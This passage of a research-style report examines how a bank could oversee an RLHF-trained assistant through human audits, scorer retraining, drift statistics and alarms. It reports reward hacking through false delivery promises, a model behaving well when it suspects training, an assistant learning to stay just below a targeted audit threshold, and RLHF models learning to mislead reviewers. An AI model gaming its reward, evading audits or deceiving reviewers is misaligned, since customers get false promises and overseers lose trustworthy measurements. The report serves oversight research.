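Developers can also search for catastrophic failures instead of waiting for them to occur. Christiano describes a game in which a second model invents situations to try to provoke a catastrophic action. Each success becomes a training example with a penalty, and the system returns to real work only after the second model has failed a set number of times. He sees serious problems with relying on this alone. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* lists several: users may find inputs that the search missed, some may search with greater resources than the developer had,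 and an intelligent system may behave well when it suspects that it is in training. Rarer behaviour also takes more computation to find.

### Whether an accurate predictor makes people unnecessary

If the predictor became accurate enough, random human checks might seem pointless. A committee that reviews an AI system's proposals is part of the physical world, and a sufficiently good model could predict its verdict like any other event. Consulting the real committee would then add cost and delay but no information. It could even add risk, because a system can flatter or mislead real people, and a prediction inside the software may be harder to manipulate. People's answers can also change with the wording of a question, and a good model of their values might be less sensitive to wording.

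The main argument for human checks is that only human judgements can establish that the predictor is accurate and that it stays accurate as people's values change. Developers can reduce the number of checks once the predictor has proved reliable, but without any checks they couldn't tell if it stopped being reliable.

Neither side expects people to judge everything. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) argues that an advanced system would need billions or trillions of evaluations of its plans, so it must rely on a learned substitute for its supervisor. The post raises but does not answer the question of what happens when the substitute and the supervisor judge differently. A commenter points out that if imagined approval diverges from what is actually good, no feedback loop corrects it.

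The disagreement is partly about what counts as an accurate prediction. A check directly measures whether the predictor gives the answer that a reviewer would give today. It only imperfectly measures whether the predictor gives the answer that people would reach after long reflection, because the predictor could be right when the reviewer is wrong. That is a reason to give reviewers more time and information, but it does not show how a developer could confirm the predictor's accuracy without reviewers.

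The evidence so far favours keeping the checks. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, only the human study showed that people did not prefer the assistant trained with the simplest user predictor. Removing the last few checks would also save very little time, since ten checks a day at three minutes each take half an hour.

### Random cases or informative ones

With random checks, reviewers spend much of their time on routine replies. In *Efficient feedback*, Christiano himself suggests concentrating on the cases most likely to improve the predictor, an approach called active learning.

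*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) gives an example of what targeted human checks can achieve. An AI rater checked 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers for factual accuracy. It judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of judgements that agreed with the majority. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human answers for only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

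That is a useful gain from checking 15% of the cases. However, the published percentages imply that the AI rater made about 236 errors, and that only about 111 of them were among the 280 sentences. The rater was confident about the other 125, so under this rule no person would see them. The bank's scorer could easily be just as confident about the false promise. A random check would find some of these errors because it selects cases regardless of the model's confidence.

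When the purpose is to train a model, the results conflict. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) found that choosing pairs of answers adaptively was significantly better than choosing them at random when few labels were available. Their best method borrows the Swiss system from chess tournaments and selects the pairs expected to provide the most information. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) introduces methods that favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. In simulations from *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023), a system that chose which outcomes to label did only slightly worse than one that labelled all 50,000.

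*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active learning in a setting closer to the bank's. The assistants had up to 7 billion parameters and kept writing new answers as they learned. They were trained with DPO on pairs of answers labelled by other models. The active method first picked the prompts about which the assistant was most uncertain, then the pairs of answers that differed most in the reward implied by the assistant's own probabilities. It did not consistently improve win rate over random choice, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. The researchers suggest that an assistant's current answers are already informative enough for a random sample to work well.

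Oh and colleagues did find one advantage of active selection. Gemma-2B, a small model, sometimes lost much of its general ability when it trained on random pairs. With one of the scorers, its average result on standard tests fell by 9.55 percentage points with random selection (standard deviation 15.90 between runs) but rose by 0.06 points with active selection (standard deviation 0.36). Stronger models benefited much less. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, so another might do better.

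The bank could reasonably split its 2,000 reviews, using some for cases where the scorer's confidence is low and choosing the rest at random. The targeted reviews would correct more known weaknesses per hour, but only the random ones would give every unnoticed fault a chance of being found.

### Auditing the reward during training

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues tested how often to audit, and whether to do so at random, by building audits into the reward. They used the Qwen assistant with the Qwen scorer, and the gold reward took the place of a human reviewer. An answer that escaped an audit earned the scorer's reward as usual. An audited answer earned

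gold reward − F × max(0, excess − tolerance)

The excess is the scorer's reward minus the gold reward, and F sets the size of the fine. The researchers set the tolerance so that 90% of the original assistant's answers would not have been fined.

Suppose the scorer gives a false promise 2.0, the gold reward is 0.5 and the tolerance is 0.5. The score exceeds the gold reward by 1.5, which is 1.0 over the tolerance. If audited, the promise earns −4.5 when F is 5 and −49.5 when F is 50. If the chance of an audit is 20% in the first case and 2% in the second, the average fine per answer is the same. In a classic economic model of crime, the two arrangements would deter equally well.

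After each training run, two judge models from an unrelated family compared the trained and original assistants' answers to 300 prompts. Their comparisons were the measure of success because the gold reward was now part of the training.

| Type of audit | Share audited | F | Win rate against the original assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 66.6% |
| Random | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| Random | 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
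| Random | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Random, without fines | 5% | 0 | 68.0% |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% |
| Every answer, without fines | 100% | 0 | 75.7% |

Frequent small fines worked better than rare large ones. Among the three random arrangements with fines, each tenfold rise in the audit rate added 3.9 percentage points to the win rate (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5). Using either judge alone gave nearly the same figure. The 2% audits cut the share of the scorer's gain that gold reward did not support from 41% to 20%. However, the judges rated the answers hardly any better than those from training without audits.

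Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to erratic training. At the 2% rate, a few answers with enormous fines dominated the updates. More frequent audits also put more gold reward into the training, which could improve the assistant without any deterrence. The researchers checked for this with the run without fines, but only at the 5% rate. That run gained 1.4 points over no audits, compared with 4.3 with fines. At 20%, the extra gold reward may explain more of the result.

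Most of the improvement came from raising the audit rate from 2% to 5%. Raising it from 5% to 20% quadrupled the number of audits but added only half a point. Two remedies that used no audits produced lower win rates than no remedy. Penalizing long answers gave 60.4%, and taking the lower score from two scorers of different families gave 61.4%.

The targeted audits checked an answer whenever the main scorer's rating exceeded that of a scorer from another family by more than a fixed threshold. The researchers set the threshold to select 5% of answers, but the share rose to 8.2% because the two scorers disagreed more as the assistant changed. Targeted audits had a win rate 2.3 points higher than random audits at 5%, with an interval from −1.0 to 5.3, so chance could explain the difference. Per thousand audits, random checks added 0.28 points and targeted ones 0.26. The number of random audits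 was also predictable, which matters if the auditors are people with fixed working hours.

When a fixed threshold triggers audits, the assistant can learn to stay just below it. Taxpayers sometimes report incomes just below the level at which a higher rate begins, and economists detect this by looking for an unusual number of people there. Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the assistant's answers. With targeted audits, 3.7% more answers than expected fell just below the threshold (interval 0.1% to 7.5%). With random audits, which have no threshold to avoid, the excess was 0.1% (−1.1% to 1.3%). The difference was 3.6 points (−0.2 to 7.6). This is a weak sign that the assistant was learning to avoid audits, and the rising audit rate shows that it did not do so on a large scale.

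The bank could not copy these audits exactly. The gold reward came from models that produced scores immediately and without fatigue, while human scores would arrive late and vary between reviewers. The lowest audit rate in the experiment was ten times the bank's 0.2%, and even that had little effect.

### Retraining the scorer on new judgements

An audit that changes the reward for one answer directly affects only that answer. If the bank uses the same judgement to retrain the scorer, it can also improve the scores of exchanges that nobody checked. Repeating this as the assistant changes is called iterated RLHF, and Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied it over four rounds. Each round had four steps:

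1. The current assistant writes pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts.
2. A gold model with 7 billion parameters, standing in for people, picks the better answer in each pair.
3. A much smaller scorer trains on these choices.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the assistant for 6,000 steps with the new scorer.

If the first scorer overrates warm promises, they become common in the next round's pairs. The gold model rates them lower, so the second scorer learns not to reward them.

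Overoptimisation shrank with each round. In the first round, the assistant's gold reward fell below zero once its KL divergence from the original assistant exceeded about 200, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at such distances. The gap between the scorer's rewards and gold rewards also narrowed, but for most versions of the method the gains diminished after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The researchers stopped there, so they could not tell whether many more rounds would remove it.

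The choice of comparisons used to train each round's scorer made a large difference. Training on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Training on only the latest 1,000, or on a mixed sample of the same size, also helped, but less. Part of the advantage of pooling comes from the larger training set. But newer data must matter too, because the scorers trained on only the latest comparisons did much better than the first scorer with no more data.

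Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping the old scorers and averaging their scores or their weights. With the smallest scorers, this worked about as well as using the latest one alone. Averaging the scores or taking the lowest one worked better with larger scorers, and by the fourth round came close to the result from pooling the data.

The assistant's starting point mattered just as much. Restarting from the original assistant in every round gave the most reliable results. When the researchers continued from the latest assistant instead, it could not recover from earlier overoptimisation, even with a newer scorer, partly because its answers had become less varied and reinforcement learning had fewer alternatives to reinforce. Starting from a point between the original and latest assistants gave steady improvement on average but did not fix the worst runs.

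For the bank, this means a corrected scorer may not be enough to remove a habit of making false promises. The bank might have to go back to a version of the assistant from before the habit began and train it with the new scorer. Reviewers would also have to rank at least two of the four replies the assistant wrote, because a single score for the reply the customer saw does not provide a comparison.

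The assistants in this study had only 410 million parameters and the scorers at most 160 million, so the number of useful rounds could differ for a large system. The gold model was also consistent and, by definition, always right. Human reviewers are inconsistent and sometimes wrong, and retraining brings the scorer closer to whatever they decide. If they cannot see the courier's record and approve the false promise, each round will train the scorer to approve it more reliably.

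## Measuring drift from a small human-checked sample

Besides retraining the scorer, the bank can use its 2,000 weekly reviews to measure the quality of all 1,000,000 replies. The scorer rates every exchange but makes consistent mistakes, so a statistical method called prediction-powered inference combines its ratings with the reviewers' more reliable ratings of 0.2% of the exchanges.

### Correcting the scorer's average

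Suppose the scorer and the reviewers each give a reply 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it is not. Over the whole week, the scorer's average is 0.86. On the 2,000 exchanges that people checked, the scorer's average is 0.85 and the reviewers' average is 0.78, so the scorer is too generous by 0.07. Software picked those exchanges at random, so the scorer is probably about as generous on the rest. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, remove this error from the model's average:

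estimate = model's average over all exchanges + average of (human score − model score) over the checked exchanges

For the bank, this gives 0.86 + (0.78 − 0.85) = 0.79. The scorer's average alone would have understated the number of unacceptable replies by about 70,000. The combined estimate is slightly higher than the reviewers' unbiased average of 0.78 because it adjusts for their sample, which happened to be slightly harder than the week as a whole (the scorer's average was 0.85 for the sample and 0.86 for the week).

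The method works even with an inaccurate scorer. If the scorer is too generous by the same amount everywhere, the correction removes the error completely. Erratic errors make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) uses the same correction for surveys in which language models stand in for respondents.

In the definition of drift, 0.79 is the score people would give the loop's assistant. The bank can estimate the same score for an earlier version to see how much the assistant has changed.

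### How much the model's scores add

With n checked exchanges and N others, the 95% error margin is

1.96 × √[variance of (human score − model score) / n + variance of model score / N]

The second term is tiny when N is nearly a million. With human scores alone, the margin is 1.96 × √(variance of human score / n), which is ±1.8 percentage points for the bank. The model's scores therefore help only if the differences vary less than the human scores do. If the scorer wrongly accepts 9% of all replies and wrongly rejects 2%, by the reviewers' standards, the two disagree on 11% of exchanges and the margin shrinks to ±1.4 points. Matching that precision with human scores alone would take about 3,300 reviews.

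If the disagreement rises above about 17.6%, the combined estimate becomes less precise than the human average. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by adding a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (model's average over all exchanges − model's average on the checked ones)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 gives the human average. Software chooses the λ that gives the smallest margin. The table shows the effect for the bank, keeping the averages on the checked exchanges at 0.85 and 0.78.

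| Exchanges on which scorer and reviewers disagree | Margin with λ at 1 | Margin with best λ | Human reviews saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | ±1.1 | ±1.1 | 63% |
| 11% | ±1.4 | ±1.4 | 43% |
| 18% | ±1.8 | ±1.6 | 18% |
| 30% | ±2.4 | ±1.8 | 0% |

The last column is the squared correlation between the human and model scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) derives this rule for comparisons between two systems and shows that, with the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than one based on human scores alone. The bank has to estimate the weight from its own sample, so this guarantee is only approximate.

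The scorer in the bottom row agrees with the reviewers 70% of the time but is useless for this purpose. Most replies are acceptable, so a scorer that accepts most of them will often agree with reviewers by chance. If the scorer and the reviewers each accepted 95% of replies independently of each other, they would agree on 90.5% of them.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that high agreement between the scorer and people does not guarantee a small bias or a reduction in the human labels needed. Agreement of 89% is compatible with a bias of up to 11 points. They also found that if the scorer agrees with people no more often than the assistant succeeds, no unbiased method of this kind can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. This limit matters more as assistants improve.

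The limit does not yet apply to the bank's scorer, which agrees with reviewers on 89% of exchanges, while the assistant succeeds on about 79%. If the assistant improved to 95% and the scorer did not improve, 2,000 reviews combined with the scorer's ratings could be at most as informative as 4,000 reviews alone. In Dorner and colleagues' tests with yes-or-no scores, the effective sample size less than doubled except when leading models judged a much weaker one. The limit does not apply where judging is much easier than doing the task, such as when the scorer can look up the courier's record.

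### Checking some exchanges more often than others

The bank might want to check disputed payments more often than questions about opening hours. Suppose 50,000 of the week's exchanges concern disputed payments. Reviewers check 1,000 of these and 1,000 of the other 950,000. They accept 60% of the first group and 80% of the second. The simple average of the two rates is 70%, which is too low for the week as a whole because disputed payments make up half of the sample but only 5% of the exchanges.

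The remedy is to weight each check by 1 divided by its probability. A checked dispute had a 2% chance of selection, so it represents 50 exchanges. Each of the other checks represents 950. The weighted average is 79%. Adding the model's scores gives

estimate = average over all exchanges of [model score + (c/π) × (human score − model score)]

where c is 1 if a person checked the exchange and 0 if not, and π is the probability of a check.

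Weighting cannot correct for exchanges that have no chance of being selected. If the bank never checked exchanges in Welsh, every reply in Welsh could be wrong without affecting the correction. Very small probabilities can make the estimate unstable. If reviewers checked an exchange that had a 1-in-100,000 chance of selection, it would represent a tenth of the week's exchanges, and a single disagreement could move the estimate by 10 points. Giving every exchange a minimum probability of selection prevents both problems.

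### Looking at the results early

An ordinary 95% interval is meant to be checked once, on a sample whose size the bank fixed in advance. If reviewers check the interval after every batch and stop as soon as it shows a problem, the chance of a false alarm can be far above 5%. But the bank would want to stop early if the assistant had started to do harm.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) describes AAELI, a method whose confidence intervals stay valid however often anyone looks at the results. With 95% probability, all the intervals in the sequence contain the true average.

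The guarantee comes from simulated bets. To test whether reviewers would accept 80% of replies, the software starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets against that rate before each check. In a simple version, an unacceptable reply multiplies the money by 1.4 and an acceptable one by 0.9. If the true rate is 80%, the bet is fair, because 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the true rate is only 70%, the money tends to grow and reaches 20 after roughly 110 checks. The software runs this test for every possible rate, discards the rates whose bets have reached 20, and reports the range that remains. AAELI's real bets also use the model scores and combine several bet sizes.

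The method also selects which exchanges people should check. It selects them at random until it has at least 30 human labels. It then estimates where human verdicts are hardest to predict and makes checks more likely there, while keeping a minimum probability of a check for every exchange. In simulations, this needed 10.4% fewer labels than uniform random checks to reach the same precision. Focusing checks where the model judges were unsure did about as well as uniform checks, and focusing them where the judges disagreed with one another did much worse.

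One test used 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers, to estimate how often a DeepSeek model chose the same answer as a person. It did so about 62% of the time. AAELI needed about 870 human labels on average to reach an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. That reduction is useful, but being able to look at the results at any time requires many more labels. If the bank looked only once, the ordinary formula would give an interval of that width with about 360 randomly chosen human labels and no model scores.

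The guarantee holds even when the judges are poor. In simulations, Gao, Hu and colleagues shifted all the judges' scores in one direction, gave the judges highly correlated errors, and made them all fail on the same 8% of cases. The intervals still contained the true average at least as often as guaranteed. But the method assumes that human labels contain no errors and that the exchanges keep coming from the same distribution.

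### When the assistant keeps changing

Training is meant to change the distribution of replies. If reviewers would accept 80% of replies in each of the first nine weeks and 70% in the tenth, the ten-week average is 79%. An interval around 79% could be correct and still not show the drop in the tenth week.

Reusing an old correction can be worse than averaging. Suppose the assistant learns to make more convincing false promises. The scorer's average rises from 0.86 to 0.88, but the share of replies that reviewers would accept falls from 0.79 to 0.74. If the bank subtracts last month's error of 0.07 from the new average, it gets 0.81 and concludes that quality has risen by 2 points, when quality has fallen by 5.

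Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal with real data. Two models answered biology questions, and other models judged whether the answers were right. Fiedler measured the quality of each judge by

J = share of right answers accepted + share of wrong answers rejected − 1

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. With error rates measured on only one of the models, a comparison confidently pointed to the wrong winner. Reusing error rates is tempting with an older correction that estimates how often the judge wrongly accepts or rejects an answer. It also tends to be less precise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports that intervals from the newer methods were 3 to 15 times shorter.

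Each new version of the assistant therefore needs its own human-checked sample. If the bank updates the assistant every day, its 2,000 weekly reviews are split into about 286 per version, and the margin of error from human scores alone grows from ±1.8 to ±4.8 points. Updating less often would leave more reviews for each version.

The bank can also compare versions more efficiently by having both answer the same customer messages. Hard questions then lower both scores, so their effect largely cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Gao, Sicilia and Shi found that this generally gave more precise comparisons on six collections of machine translations, though in theory it doesn't always. In conversations, the method works properly only for the next reply, because the customer's later messages were responses to the version in service at the time.

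If the changes are small and frequent, a rolling window is a reasonable compromise. A four-week window contains 8,000 reviews, which halves the margin of error, but a sudden 4-point drop lowers its average by only 1 point in the first week. The bank should look at both the latest week and the longer window, and compare each with a fixed early version, because a loss of half a point a week is too small to detect from one week to the next but adds up to 5 points in ten weeks.

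Some monitoring methods allow for change from the start. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine human and model labels to track a system's average error rate since monitoring began. The alarm goes off when

lower limit of average error rate so far > upper limit of original error rate + tolerance

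The researchers tested the method on a small question-answering model. Each step had one human label and 15 model labels, and at step 200 they switched to questions that the model could not answer. The average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The alarm went off at about step 500, compared with step 530 when it used only human labels.

At the bank's rate of review, the 220 checks between steps 280 and 500 would take less than a day, but most real declines would be much less severe. The default settings also allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, and lowering that limit would delay detection.

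The rule is less sensitive when a system has run for a long time, because it averages errors over the whole period since monitoring began. After a year of good service, four weeks with an error rate 10 percentage points higher would raise the average by only 0.7 points. Zhang and colleagues use a rolling window, but only to choose the weight given to the model's labels. The bank could restart the monitor with each major version.

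Measuring drift without human labels is riskier. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes alarms for models that keep adapting after release, including one that needs no labels. In an image-recognition test by Zhang and colleagues, the label-free alarm never went off, while both methods that used human labels raised an alarm.

### What a clean sample can rule out

If reviewers check 2,000 random exchanges and find no false promises, the bank can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.15%. That still allows up to 1,500 false promises a week. The limit comes from the chance of finding none, which is (1 − p)^2000 if the true rate is p, and which falls to 5% when p is about 0.15%. When reviewers find no false promises, dividing 3 by the number of exchanges checked gives approximately the same limit. If they find one, the limit rises to about 0.24%.

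| Rate to rule out | Clean checks needed | Time at 2,000 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 29 years |

All of this assumes that the assistant stays the same and that reviewers recognise every false promise they see. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles.

The model's scores do not solve this problem, and the usual formula can give a margin that is far too small. Suppose the scorer flags 40 false promises in the whole week, none of them among the 2,000 checked exchanges, and the reviewers find none in those exchanges either. The scorer and the reviewers agree on every checked exchange, so the measured difference and its variance are both zero. The formula then estimates about 40 false promises a week, with a margin of about 12. But a sample with no false promises cannot show how many the scorer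 misses, so the simple limit of 1,500 is the more reliable figure.

The bank can narrow the search if it knows what kind of error it is looking for. Suppose software finds 20,000 replies that mention a delivery date. If the bank checks 1,000 of them at random and finds no false promises, it can be 95% confident that at most about 60 of the 20,000 contain one. This estimate doesn't cover promises the software failed to recognise, such as "you'll have it before the weekend".

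### A working set of alarms

The bank needs several alarms because each detects a different kind of drift. The most direct one tracks the gap between the scorer's average and the reviewers' average on the same exchanges. In the example, the gap is 7 points with a margin of ±1.4, so a rise to 10 points would be hard to explain by chance.

The gap can also stay the same while the scorer gets worse. If wrong acceptances rise from 9% to 12% and wrong rejections from 2% to 5%, the gap is still 7 points, but total disagreement has grown from 11% to 17%. The bank should therefore track each kind of error separately.

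A second alarm compares simulated customer messages with real ones. The user predictor writes the customer's next message in real conversations, and the bank compares the shares of questions, complaints and departures with those among real customers. The bank can also track the log-probability the predictor gives to the real messages. Customers produce this evidence simply by using the assistant, so the comparison can use hundreds of thousands of exchanges and detect very small changes. A growing difference suggests that the assistant has led customers into situations the predictor did not learn about. But this alarm will not detect false promises that real customers believe, and it covers only replies the assistant sent.

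The third alarm is a scorer that the bank never uses in training. If the training scorer's average keeps rising while the other scorer's average stays flat or falls, the assistant is probably exploiting the training scorer's mistakes. This test takes little enough computation to run on every exchange, but agreement between the two scorers is weaker evidence than it looks, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Adding more votes barely helps if they share the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested majority votes on a set of difficult comparisons, and the small model Qwen3-1.7B reached 46.3% accuracy with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

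Finally, the bank should break down its results by customer group and type of request. If the acceptance rate falls by 20 points for a group that makes up 2% of exchanges, the overall average drops by only 0.4 points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that model-based evaluation can become biased or unstable when a judge is better on some parts of the data than on others. The 7-point correction may be far too small for one group and unnecessary for another.

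Random checks alone give too little information about small groups. A group that makes up 2% of cases would get about 40 of 2,000 random reviews, which leaves a margin of error of roughly ±13 points. The bank can check such groups more often and use the weights described earlier to keep the overall estimate unbiased.

Testing more groups makes a false alarm more likely. If the bank tests 20 independent groups at the 5% level and nothing has changed, there is a 64% chance of at least one alarm. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure reduces this problem by ranking the groups from smallest to largest p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing had changed. The limit is 0.25% for the smallest p-value, 0.5% for the second, and so on up to 5% for the twentieth. The procedure flags every group up to the last one that meets its limit. On average, no more than 5% of the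 flagged groups should then be false alarms.

### Keeping test labels out of training

Prediction-powered estimates are valid only if the scorer is independent of the checked sample. Suppose the bank retrains the scorer on this week's 2,000 reviews and then uses the same reviews to measure its error. The scorer may have memorised many of the answers, so its error falls from 0.07 to 0.01 on those exchanges but only to 0.06 on the other 998,000. If the scorer's new average is 0.85, the bank will estimate the assistant's quality at 0.84 when it is really 0.79.

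The bank could train on half of the reviews and test on the other half, but it would then have fewer for each. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) instead divides the labels into several parts and trains several models, leaving out a different part each time. It measures each model's error only on the part left out of that model's training. The resulting intervals were shorter than those from splitting the labels in half.

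Another solution is to use new reviews to measure the current scorer and assistant before using those reviews in the next round of training. AAELI does something similar by using only past labels to predict the next one. But once a label has been used in training, it can't provide a neutral test of the new scorer or of an assistant trained with that scorer.

Using a test to choose between versions also biases its estimate for the winner. If ten versions are equally good and each estimate has a margin of ±1.4 points, the highest estimate will be about 1.1 points too high on average. The bank should measure the winner again with reviews that were not used to choose it. For the same reason, a scorer reserved for alarms becomes less neutral each time developers use it to choose a version.

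### Testing a scorer before it replaces reviewers

The bank may also want to know whether the scorer is good enough to take over some of the reviewers' routine work. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for this that needs at least three people who have labelled the same examples. It leaves out one person at a time and compares how well the model and that person agree with the others.

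Suppose three reviewers score the same 100 exchanges. The test compares how well the scorer and the first reviewer each match the other two reviewers. The scorer matches them at least as well as she does on 85 exchanges, and she matches them at least as well as the scorer does on 90, with ties counted for both. Her advantage is 5 percentage points. The test allows the scorer to be slightly worse because it is cheaper, with a larger allowance when it would replace experts. If the allowance is 15 points, the scorer beats this reviewer as long as the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The scorer passes the test if it beats at least half of the reviewers.

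This test is more informative than an agreement rate because it accounts for how much people disagree with each other. However, if all three reviewers would approve a false promise, a scorer that also approves it will pass. The result also applies only to exchanges like those in the test. A scorer can be as good as a reviewer on last month's replies and much worse on the replies a model learns to give when it is trained for high scores.

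In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) look for weaknesses in reward models that an ordinary accuracy test would miss. They take pairs of answers for which people have already chosen the better one and change the text in ten ways that might occur in real use, such as adding typing errors or irrelevant details. They then measure how much the reward model's confidence in the better answer falls. If typing errors reduce the better answer's lead from 1 point to 0.2, the model's confidence under the Bradley-Terry formula falls from 73% to 55%. The model still picks the better answer, so its accuracy is unchanged, but it is much less reliable.

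To check that the fall is not due to chance, the software compares each pair before and after the change. If typing errors had no systematic effect, a fall in confidence would be as likely as an equally large rise. The software therefore randomly reverses the signs of the differences many times and counts how often the average is as large as the real one. It also calculates an effect size:

effect size = average fall in confidence / standard deviation of the falls

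A reward model fails only if the fall is both statistically significant and larger than a margin the developer has chosen. The margin is needed because a large enough sample can make a trivial fall significant. With a million pairs and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an average fall of 0.2 points would be 10 standard errors from zero, but the effect size would be only 0.01. Zang and colleagues test for ten kinds of change, so they use a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to limit false discoveries.

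They report that reward models with larger weaknesses of this kind also led to worse results when used to train assistants. The bank could run the test before training, using comparisons it already has. But the test covers only the changes developers think to include. Reinforcement learning may find a different weakness, such as a preference for confident delivery dates, so the bank would also need to test the scorer on replies from the newly trained assistant.

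## What reviewers and operators must be able to do

The estimates so far assume that reviewers' verdicts are correct. But reviewers disagree with one another, overlook faults and shift their verdicts towards any score they can see, and some have no power to act on what they find. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a person reviews an AI system's work but cannot exercise independent judgement. According to the paper, a reviewer needs expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection within the organisation. A bank reviewer who cannot open the courier's record lacks evidence, however careful she is. If she can open it but nobody has to act on her verdict, she lacks the authority to stop the false promises she counts.

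### When reviewers disagree

In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three expert reviewers, all economists or other quantitative social scientists with PhDs, used the same written rubric to assess the results of 280 runs of AI-assisted research. They did not know which set-up had produced each one. Their agreement, averaged over the three pairs of reviewers, was 0.67 on a measure called Cohen's kappa:

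κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. If two of the bank's reviewers each accept 79% of replies, they would agree on 67% by chance (0.79² + 0.21²). A kappa of 0.67 would mean they agree on 89%. The bank's scorer also agreed with the reviewers 89% of the time in the earlier example, so some of the mistakes the bank attributes to the scorer could be the reviewers' mistakes.

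The bank could measure how often its reviewers disagree by having two people independently score the same 200 of the 2,000 exchanges. They would disagree on about 22, which a senior reviewer with more time could settle. Disagreement has little effect on the average score if wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out, but they seldom do when faults are rare.

### Overlooking rare faults

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. They missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read just the 100 added mammograms in one session, half of which showed cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers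 missed earlier, so those seven were visible enough to detect.

The radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But laboratory studies also link rarity to missed targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed four times as many targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did.

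To see what this does to an audit, let f be the true share of faulty replies, m the share of faults that reviewers miss, and a the share of sound replies that they wrongly flag. Then

recorded fault rate = f × (1 − m) + (1 − f) × a

Suppose reviewers flag 20 of the 2,000 replies as false promises, a recorded rate of 1%. If they miss 30% of false promises and never raise a false alarm, the true rate is 1% / 0.7, or 1.43%. That means about 14,300 false promises a week instead of 10,000. But if they also wrongly flag 0.5% of sound replies, the true rate is 0.72%. A low false-alarm rate can outweigh a much higher miss rate because sound replies far outnumber false promises. A senior reviewer can recheck 20 flagged replies in an hour or two, so the main remaining problem is the misses.

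The scorer's ratings cannot correct for reviewers' misses, because prediction-powered inference adjusts the scorer to match the reviewers. The bank has to measure the misses directly. Evans and colleagues suggest that their method, inserting cases with known answers into ordinary work, could serve as a routine audit. If a reviewer misses 15 of 50 planted false promises, the estimated miss rate, m, is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 44%. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from 1.2% to 1.8%, and allowing for chance variation in the original 20 would widen that range.

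The bank should spread the planted cases over several months, because 50 in one week would nearly triple the number of false promises in the sample and could make reviewers more alert than usual. It must also leave the planted cases out of the fault count. Planting cases measures reviewers' performance but may not improve it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases was no better than having a second person screen the same images.

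### Wrong answers that look right

Training can also make faults harder to recognise. A scorer trained on human judgements is likely to share people's blind spots, so reviewers may also miss the faults of an assistant that exploits the scorer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks, using models with 7 billion parameters.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Reviewers had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. In the programming task, reviewers had ten minutes to decide whether a Python program was correct, and they could write tests and run the program. Thirty-five of the reviewers were experienced in reading and question-answering, and the other 10 were students experienced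 in Python.

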